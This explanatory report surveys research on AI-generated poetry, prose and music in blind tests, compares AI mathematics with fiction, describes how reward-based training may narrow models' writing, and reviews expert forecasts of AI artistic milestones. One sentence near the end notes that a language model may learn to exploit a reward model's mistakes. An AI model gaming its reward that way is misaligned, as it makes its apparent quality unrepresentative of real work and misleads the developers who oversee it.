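Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of AI poetry in 2024. They took five short, fairly obscure poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Whitman and Sylvia Plath. They told ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results, good or bad. Each participant read one named poet's five poems and the five imitations, then guessed which were which (Davis 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*). The 1,634 participants did slightly worse than chance. The five poems they thought least likely to be written by a human were all by real poets, according to Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*.

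In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that the poems were by people and another that they were by AI, and didn't tell a third group who wrote them. The third group rated ChatGPT's poems more highly than those by people.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses, they wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI poems. They seem to have mistaken the human poems' difficulty for a machine's incoherence. If so, they noticed a difference between the two kinds of poem but misinterpreted it, as the teachers who took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's may have done.

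Davis shows that a simple rule could easily tell most of the AI poems from the human ones. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88 per cent of both the AI poems and the human ones. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, which gives it an unfair advantage, but it also correctly classified 85 per cent of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. So readers failed largely because they did not know what to look for, and Davis expects that a few labelled examples would have taught them. He also found that one of the "AI" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, so readers who called it human were right.

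Most participants knew little about poetry, and about 90 per cent read it a few times a year or less. Those who reported more experience did not do measurably better. Davis considers the real Whitman incomparably better than the imitation but thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what casual readers enjoy but weak evidence of which poems are better.

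Readers' guesses about authorship partly reflect what they enjoy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of 230 people in the uninformed group, who had guessed each poem's source after rating it. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each additional point they had given it on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if they had chosen it as their favourite. The data cannot show whether people take beauty as a sign of a human maker or enjoy a work more once they believe a person made it. Either way, a machine can do well on a test of authorship by producing work that people like. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an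 AI-generated picture as their favourite.

### Trained and untrained readers of prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a harder test. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same detailed instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages, and no writer judged their own work.

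Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage about the same events and chose the one with better writing. They also chose the one closer to the author's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study with the same writers, reports that the judges could see the author's original for this second question. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 authors, and repeated the comparison.

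They report the results as odds ratios, which can make preferences look stronger than they were. If judges choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing the human one:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means the AI passage won about 2.9 times for every loss, or 74 per cent of the time. The table gives the published percentages for the fine-tuned model and, for the ordinary models, percentages calculated with the formula.

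| Judges | Question | Chose AI, ordinary models | Chose AI, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |

Before the AI was fine-tuned, trained writers and general readers disagreed about which passages were better. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. At 0.08, two general readers would agree about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The general readers' slight preference for AI was therefore an average of very different tastes.

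If taste means agreement with experts, the trained writers are right by definition in this dispute. Their consensus may partly reflect a style that writing programmes teach, and they had written the competing passages themselves. But these biases should also have worked against the fine-tuned model, and they chose its passages 58 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval roughly 52 to 63).

The fine-tuned model did better because it was trained on more of the right books. EMI had likewise improved when Cope gave it scores as well as rules. This training would not have made ChatGPT better at arithmetic or planning, so a forecaster should not count the jump from 27 to 58 per cent as progress towards general intelligence. Part of the gain came from removing habits that make AI prose recognisable. A detection program flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary models' passages but only 3 per cent of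 the fine-tuned model's. However, clichés and similar features accounted for only about a sixth of the link between detectable AI prose and the trained writers' dislike of it, so most of that dislike remains unexplained.

### How often a guesser would fail Deezer's test

In November 2025, Deezer announced that 97 per cent of people could not tell AI-generated music from human music. The figure came from an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that October (Deezer, 2025). Respondents heard three tracks, two of them made by AI, and had to say whether each was AI-generated.

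The 97 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as failing. According to *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, listeners failed if they misjudged any of the three tracks. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, and so fail 87.5 per cent of the time. The Independent's *Humans can no longer distinguish AI music from real music, study finds* describes failure as not picking out the human track, in which case a guesser would fail two times in three. The first definition fits Deezer's description of the task better.

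Many people who can tell the difference fail a test with such a strict pass mark. A listener who judged 80 per cent of tracks correctly would still fail almost half the time. So the 97 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people can't tell the difference at all.

Even so, the listeners did worse than guessers. Of 9,000 people tossing coins, about 1,125 would have passed, and only about 270 listeners did. One explanation is that people assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. Suppose a listener hears no difference between the tracks and calls each one human with probability *q*. To pass, she must call the human track human and the other two artificial, so her chance is

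$$q\,(1-q)^2$$

This is 12.5 per cent when *q* is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin for each track, and 3.2 per cent when *q* is 0.8, which is very close to what Deezer found. The survey therefore fits listeners who hear no difference and call four in five tracks human.

The result is also consistent with listeners hearing a difference but misinterpreting it. The three clips were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The recording's age may have made it sound odd to some listeners. And if everyone heard the same three clips, more listeners would not show whether other AI music is equally convincing. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it promotes its own tool for detecting AI music and has applied for patents on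 that tool.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a better design. Each listener heard several pairs of songs, each pair with one human and one AI-generated song, and said which was which. The human songs came from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed, so it could not have included AI songs by mistake. With random pairs, listeners did no better than guessing. Scientific American reports that listeners were right 53 per cent of the time in a song-pair test with music from Suno, and that the result was different when the two songs were similar in style. Similar pairs should be easier, because a listener who compares a ballad with a dance track has to ignore many differences that have nothing to do with AI.

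A more general problem is that these tests reward imitation. A program that invented a beautiful new style might fail because nobody had heard a person write that way. Asking listeners to rate the music instead does not entirely solve the problem. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that inexperienced listeners may confuse the quality of the music with that of the recording, which would favour a clean AI track over a noisy one from 1970.

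### Newer models and longer texts

By 2026, better models had made short AI poems harder to identify. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers classified haiku, very short poems of Japanese origin, as human or AI-generated. They were correct in 193 of 288 judgements (67 per cent) when the AI poems came from LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, and in 142 of 288 (49 per cent) when they came from GPT-5, a 2025 model. The study used only 12 human haiku, and such short poems give a model few chances to make mistakes.

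*Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested better-read judges. People in a workshop coached a model to write as a poet called Naomi Efron. Fifty humanities students and graduates then each judged whether a human had written each of six poems, three by the model and three by established poets. They called the established poets' work human 54 per cent of the time and the model's 52 per cent. Their average accuracy was 51 per cent, with an interval of 45 to 57, so the test could have missed a slight ability to tell the two apart.

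None of these tests shows whether a model can write a good long book, because many of the ways a long book can fail do not appear in a short passage. If a writer contradicts an earlier chapter once every 5,000 words, a 100,000-word novel will contain about 20 contradictions, but a 450-word excerpt has only about a 9 per cent chance of including one. Even then, a judge who had not read the earlier chapter could not notice it. Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the models of their time could not sustain a plot over thousands of words unaided, but reply that novelists also build books from short passages and that an excerpt captures the voice a writer must keep up throughout. Their argument supports using excerpts to judge sentences, but not to judge the separate skill of assembling passages into a novel.

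The closest thing to a blind test of longer work is a study of translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared a professional translation of an 8,000-word excerpt with one by AI. When they read closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 choices (68 per cent). When they read for immersion, they preferred it in 19 of 30 (63 per cent), which was not statistically significant. The percentages are similar, so the second result may have missed significance only because there were so few choices. Translators start with a finished plot and characters, so the study does not test the ability to create them, which is the hardest part of a long work for models.

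### What the label "AI" does to ratings

Researchers who study labels keep the text the same and change what they tell readers about its author. In the second poetry experiment, people who believed the poems were AI-generated rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had written them. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* and found consistently lower ratings for creative writing that people thought AI had written or helped to write. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the bias seems very hard to overcome. Because the text stays the same, a lower rating under the AI label is not evidence that AI writes worse than people do.

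*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many ways, with versions by GPT-4. Labelling a passage as human-written shifted preferences towards it by 13.7 percentage points among 556 people and by 34.3 points among 13 AI models that judged the same passages. A model that follows labels this closely is a poor substitute for a human judge, unless researchers also hide from it who wrote each passage.

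*Know Your Author* (2026), a smaller experiment, found no reliable effect from labelling. About 250 readers each rated one of two AI-generated stories. The average rating was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named AI, and 4.37 with no label. The gap between the two labels is about 4 per cent, not far from Raj and colleagues' average. Ratings varied so much between readers that a study this size could easily miss a real penalty of 6 per cent, so its result does not contradict theirs.

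The quality of a text can affect readers' ratings more than its label does. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. They tended to rate ChatGPT's stories higher but still valued human authorship more. Because there were only three stories of each kind, one weak human story could account for much of the difference in ratings. Labels may also affect readers' behaviour less than they affect readers' opinions. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes another experiment, in which participants said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on a story whether it was labelled as written by a person or by AI.

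### Chiang's objection and the forecaster's reply

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang would not accept any of these results as evidence that machines make art. In a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", he argued that art requires someone with something to communicate to make a great many choices. A novelist chooses nearly every word, while someone who types a short prompt makes only a few choices and leaves the program to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices or by imitating a particular writer. The program doesn't intend to communicate anything. Like Jefferson's demand that a machine write from felt emotion, Chiang's condition concerns where a work comes from, so readers can't check it from the text alone.

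On his view, people can still make art with a program if they make enough of the choices. By that standard, Lee and Choi have a good claim to their Korean ballad, but Porter and Machery have almost none to ChatGPT's poems, because they gave a one-line instruction and kept whatever came out.

A forecaster can reply that she is predicting only the product. If she says that readers will prefer a machine's stories by a certain year, whether she is right doesn't depend on what the machine intended or whether anyone calls the stories art. This seems correct, because a definition of art can't determine what people will choose in a blind test, nor can a definition be refuted by what they choose.

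But Chiang also expects averaged choices to produce dull writing. The trained writers' dislike of the ordinary models' prose supports this. The fine-tuned model is harder for him to explain, because the same readers slightly preferred its work to that of skilled people. He could plausibly answer that its good choices were originally Han Kang's or Rushdie's, but young novelists also learn from those writers. He would need to say how many choices a writer can borrow before the work stops being their own, and why a reader who enjoys it should care.

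In her reply, the forecaster assumes that people value the product separately from its maker, but the labelling experiments show that this is only partly true. Her forecast is incomplete until she says whether the audience will know that a machine wrote the work. A 6 per cent penalty would rarely cause a story that people really liked to fail. But those experiments measured reactions to short texts by authors the readers had no attachment to, and someone who has followed a poet for twenty years might mind much more on learning that a machine wrote the poems.

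## Language models' mathematics compared with their fiction and poetry

Unlike a program that only makes music, a language model can show whether artistic ability comes with general ability, because the same model writes proofs, stories and poems. If aesthetic ability comes with reasoning, the models that improved so much at mathematics by 2026 should also have become much better writers. Their mathematics seems to have improved more than their fiction, but researchers have measured the fiction far less well, and developers can train a model to do mathematics more easily than to write.

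### The mathematics of 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

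OpenAI has also reported results on previously unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten, following an earlier disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Anthropic and Google have reported advances too, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems.

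Nobody has yet verified most of these results. About 42 per cent of the main ones come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he told Scientific American that claims about how little help the model had should count as unverified until other people can run the model (Engadget's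 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

Lean verifies only the Lean version of a proof, and the accompanying paper may differ from it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*).

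Some of the manuscripts are also very badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. So a model can apparently prove a theorem and fail to explain it in the same document. However, OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and may not have tried hard to make them readable. The mathematician Hector Pasten thought the ones he saw were better at citing other people's work.

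### The fiction of the same generation

OpenAI has not released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders cannot test its fiction. The nearest substitutes are evaluations of models released a few months earlier.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with a model that its researchers had trained to write books. Language models extracted information from each text, and fixed rules then determined whether the text met a criterion of good storytelling. The two general-purpose models scored well on clarity and on consistency from one passage to the next. All the models did poorly at holding back background information until a scene needed it, though the specialized model did much better than the other two. The researchers suspect this is because companies train assistants to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, while a novelist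 often has to delay both. This is plausible, but the researchers were testing their own model on criteria they had chosen, and the scores do not measure whether anyone enjoyed the stories.

Writers who have worked with language models complain of clichés, missing subtext and moralistic, predictable endings. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with professional writers, collects these complaints from earlier research and adds that newer models appear to be improving. The best evidence from expert judges is even older, because *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, in which trained writers disliked the prose of ordinary models, used models from 2024.

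*Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) tested whether models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could identify a text's human or AI author from a single sample. As the title indicates, they could. If one sample is enough, AI prose probably still has recognizable habits. These are not necessarily a fault, since readers can also recognize many good novelists from one page.

None of these evaluations had expert readers compare GPT-6 Astra's fiction with that of skilled writers. The apparent gap between mathematics and fiction therefore comes partly from comparing the newest models' mathematics with older models' fiction, and the real gap could be smaller.

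### Why training may favour mathematics

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including textbooks and novels. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's answers a reward and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In mathematics the reward can be *verifiable*, which means that a program can check the answer. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two reach the right answer. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0. A common method then subtracts the average reward from each:

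$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The average is 0.25, so each correct solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Developers can repeat this on huge numbers of problems without anyone reading a solution. The checker can also reward a method that no person would have thought of, because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it.

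No program can check whether a story is good, so developers usually start from people's preferences. Raters read two answers and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

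$$p_{\text{old}} \times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the scores change the model more.

Suppose the task is to write a metaphor for time, and raters slightly prefer familiar metaphors. The numbers below are invented, and β is 0.5.

| Metaphor | Probability before training | Score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 50% | 1.0 | 78% |
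| A weaver | 30% | 0.5 | 17% |
| A glacier | 20% | 0 | 4% |

Training can turn raters' mild preference for the familiar into a very strong tendency in the model. These scores mean that raters would choose the river over the weaver only 62 per cent of the time, but after training the river appears between four and five times as often as the weaver, and the glacier almost disappears.

The example assumes that raters prefer what is familiar. Some readers liked ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand, which is some evidence for this. Preferences about writing are also noisy. In the blind tests of prose, two general readers agreed about which passage was better only slightly more often than chance, so a reward model trained on such choices would learn an average of conflicting tastes.

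Verifiable rewards can also narrow the range of a model's answers, but this matters less in mathematics than in fiction, because one correct proof is enough to establish a theorem, while people who ask for a story want different ones.

### How alike the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how varied models' answers are. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for the main experiment. Each of 25 models answered every chosen request 50 times, with settings that normally encourage variety. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

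The average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar as a single model's, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced identical mottos for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a vocabulary, however original they are. They looked at pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8.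 Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains under the fairer comparison.

It also holds in a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' models. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

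Neither group knows how often people would say "river". The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may simply have learned a human cliché. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online trial with paid volunteers but did not use the answers because they suspected that most came from AI. The studies therefore show that models repeat themselves and one another, but not that they are less varied than people.

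Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but candidates include training on preferences and overlapping training data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) separates these two better because it compares the same models before and after the later stages of training. Seven versions of two small open models wrote 1,389 very short stories, and the later stages made the stories more predictable. That fits the preference explanation, though models of this size may not behave like GPT-6 Astra.

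Attempts to restore variety have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried a way of choosing words designed to increase diversity, but 61.2 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success by rewording the request. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

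### Models as judges

A model with good taste could in principle help train a better writer. Developers would have the model score stories, then use those scores as the reward.

Language models do not yet seem to judge prose well enough to provide the reward for training. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model scored human and AI stories on eleven aspects of creativity, without knowing who had written them. The model's scores differed significantly from people's on all eleven, and it favoured the AI stories. On some aspects it gave every AI story the same score. A model would learn nothing from such scores, because each one minus the average is zero.

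Other studies find partial agreement between AI judges and human readers. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between an AI judge's scores and readers' scores, though the judge scored stories an average of 5.7 points higher out of 100. The study had only 15 stories, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, the average correlation between seven models' fluency ratings and people's was 0.30 for human texts and 0.36 for AI texts. People also disagree with one another about stories, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings.

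Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge every answer or pair of answers, which gave them enough ratings to study this disagreement. They compared the 31,250 human judgments with the scores of language models, reward models and AI judges. Agreement fell when answers were of similar quality and when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models handle such cases poorly. But we would expect some of this drop from any judge, because correlations shrink among answers of similar quality, as they do among people with similarly high IQs. To show that the models are especially weak here, Jiang and colleagues would have to compare them with a single human judge on the same answers.

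These studies mostly measure agreement with ordinary readers rather than experts. *Fabula* cites research that found models in late 2023 could not apply tests of creative writing designed for experts to use, but that result is old.

Models may do better with pictures. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) reports, from other work and not its own tests, that models which handle both images and text often agree with people about what looks beautiful, and that developers use such judgments to steer picture generators towards styles people like. It adds that the models' judgments rest on statistical associations and not on any experience of the picture, which would mean that these models have some taste without aesthetic experience.

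*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that the later stages of training made the small models' own stories more predictable, but hardly increased their preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. If large models are similar, a model could be a better critic of dull prose than its own writing suggests.

### What the general factor leaves out

Researchers have also looked for a counterpart of *g* in language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of several hundred models on a dozen tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor explained much of this pattern. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found that three factors described its data better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language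 modelling.

These analyses leave open whether models' skill at creative writing correlates with their other abilities, because they used benchmarks that a program can mark. None of the tests asked for a poem and had poets judge the result. The general factor therefore describes success at tasks with checkable answers. Creative writing would belong with those tasks if scores for it had a high loading on the factor, meaning a strong correlation with it.

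Researchers could find out by having experts rate fiction from several dozen models and adding the ratings to the analysis. AI judges would be unsuitable because they may favour AI prose for reasons unrelated to quality. The loading seems likely to be at least moderate, because larger models are generally better, and this probably includes their grammar and ability to keep track of a plot. Even if the loading were high, some models could be large exceptions, such as the version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on a single novelist's books.

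### Better rewards or a lasting gap

There is some evidence that better rewards will close the gap. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing full proofs, which people graded. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore help with long written work as well as short answers that a program can check.

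A proof is still much easier to grade than a story, because competent graders nearly always agree eventually on whether it is correct. Two of the model's developers, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American that many tasks an AGI would face cannot easily be judged this way.

Developers are trying to make writing easier to grade. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained models with rubrics, which break the quality of a text into separate criteria. Four experts rated anonymous samples and gave the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) an average score of 0.741, against 0.684 for a rival four times its size. Better rewards seem to have made up for the model's smaller size, but the experts did not compare either model with a good human writer.

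*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, in which Claude Opus 4.1 plays an expert critic who dislikes clichés and "over-wrought elements". A written description of good taste replaces thousands of human choices. The approach can be only as good as the model's judgment, which the studies of AI judges give reasons to doubt.

Using real experts would avoid that problem, but it would be very expensive. If an expert needs five minutes to read and judge a story, a million judgments would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. A program can check a million numerical answers almost at once. A reward model trained on a smaller number of expert judgments can score other stories, but the language model may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

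People who expect the gap to last can also point to the models' unevenness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes their abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Years of growth have not removed this unevenness, so growth alone may not remove the weaknesses in models' fiction. But models are still bad at counting objects even though the answers can be checked, so a missing reward cannot be the only reason for their weaknesses.

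If each new model wins more blind comparisons with skilled writers without extra training on fiction, that would be good evidence that reasoning, or whatever improves along with it, brings aesthetic ability. If models improve only after developers pay novelists to grade the models' stories, that would show that engineers can train a model to write well, as they trained it to do mathematics. In that case, a forecaster should not expect the next advance in mathematics to produce better novels.

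## Expert forecasts of a Top 40 song and a bestselling novel

In a series of surveys, AI researchers have forecast when machines will achieve various mathematical and artistic feats. In 2023 they expected that machines could write a hit song and a bestselling novel more than a decade before they could routinely prove publishable theorems. By late 2026 the mathematical ability seemed to have come first. The forecasts also show whether the experts treated a hit or a bestseller as a sign that general AI was near.

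### The questions

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2023, about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part. Each forecast four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds those from 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran a similar survey in late 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyses the forecasts of 296 researchers.

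Three of AI Impacts' tasks are artistic. One is to "compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", and "the system should output the complete song as an audio file". Another is to "produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", for example one that experienced listeners could not tell from a new Taylor Swift song. The third is to write a "novel or short story good enough to make it" onto the *New York Times* best-seller list.

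AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible, which means that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". The Top 40 milestone is therefore met once a laboratory could make a song good enough to chart, even if none chooses to. Zhang and colleagues asked when someone would achieve each task and make the result public, because outsiders can check that more easily. Their question is stricter, so an expert who answered both should give it the same date or a later one.

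The wording of the artistic tasks doesn't specify how much people may help. By contrast, AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023, such as building a website that takes payments, and required the machine to do each one without further human input. If a laboratory generated ten thousand songs, let a producer pick the best, and that song reached the Top 40, the laboratory could arguably claim the milestone.

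The surveys also covered two versions of general AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when, without human help, machines could do every task better and at a lower cost than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could do every occupation better and at a lower cost than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and exclude advantages people have only because they are human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury.

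### How three answers become one date

Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that rises from 0 towards 100 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's points so that they could read off a probability for any year. The gamma family has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. When the shape is 2, the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years is

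$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{\theta}\right)e^{-t/\theta}$$

where θ is the scale in years. Suppose someone thinks a machine bestseller is 10 per cent likely within 3 years, 50 per cent within 10 and 90 per cent within 23. A curve with a scale of 6 years gives 9, 50 and 90 per cent, which is a good fit.

The next step is to average the probabilities for each year across respondents. The table shows these averages for three invented people whose curves have scales of 3, 6 and 30 years.

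| Years from the survey | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 1% | 24% | 20% |
| 10 | 85% | 50% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 85% | 14% | 66% | 85% |
| 40 | 100% | 99% | 38% | 79% | 99% |

The mean reaches 50 per cent after about 11 years, which is the date Grace and colleagues would report. AI Impacts calls the averaged curve the "aggregate forecast" in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The middle respondent's answer here would be 10 years, not 11, although the 11-year date is often called a median. Because of the sceptic, the gap is much larger at 90 per cent, which the mean reaches after about 73 years and the median after 23.

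Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. Such errors hardly affect the combined forecast, but the choice between mean and median affects it a lot. Zhang and colleagues instead drew one curve from the median shape and median scale across respondents.

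How the researchers asked the question mattered even more. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Dates from these surveys can easily be wrong by a decade, but comparing two tasks is safer when the researchers asked about both in the same way.

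### The dates

| Survey | Bestseller, 50% chance | HLMI, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, reanalysed by Zhang and colleagues | 2059 | 2058 |
| 2019 (GovAI) | 2034 | 2060 |
| 2022 | Later than in 2023 | 2060 |
| 2023 | By 2033 | 2047 |

Grace and colleagues chart the dates of most tasks but don't print the years, so the 2023 entry for the bestseller is an upper limit. They report that all but six of the 39 tasks had at least a 50 per cent chance of being feasible within ten years, and none of the six was artistic. The experts expected AI to imitate a particular artist first, by 2028, then to produce a Top 40 song, then a bestseller. GovAI's 2019 respondents had also expected a Top 40 song earlier than the 2016 group did.

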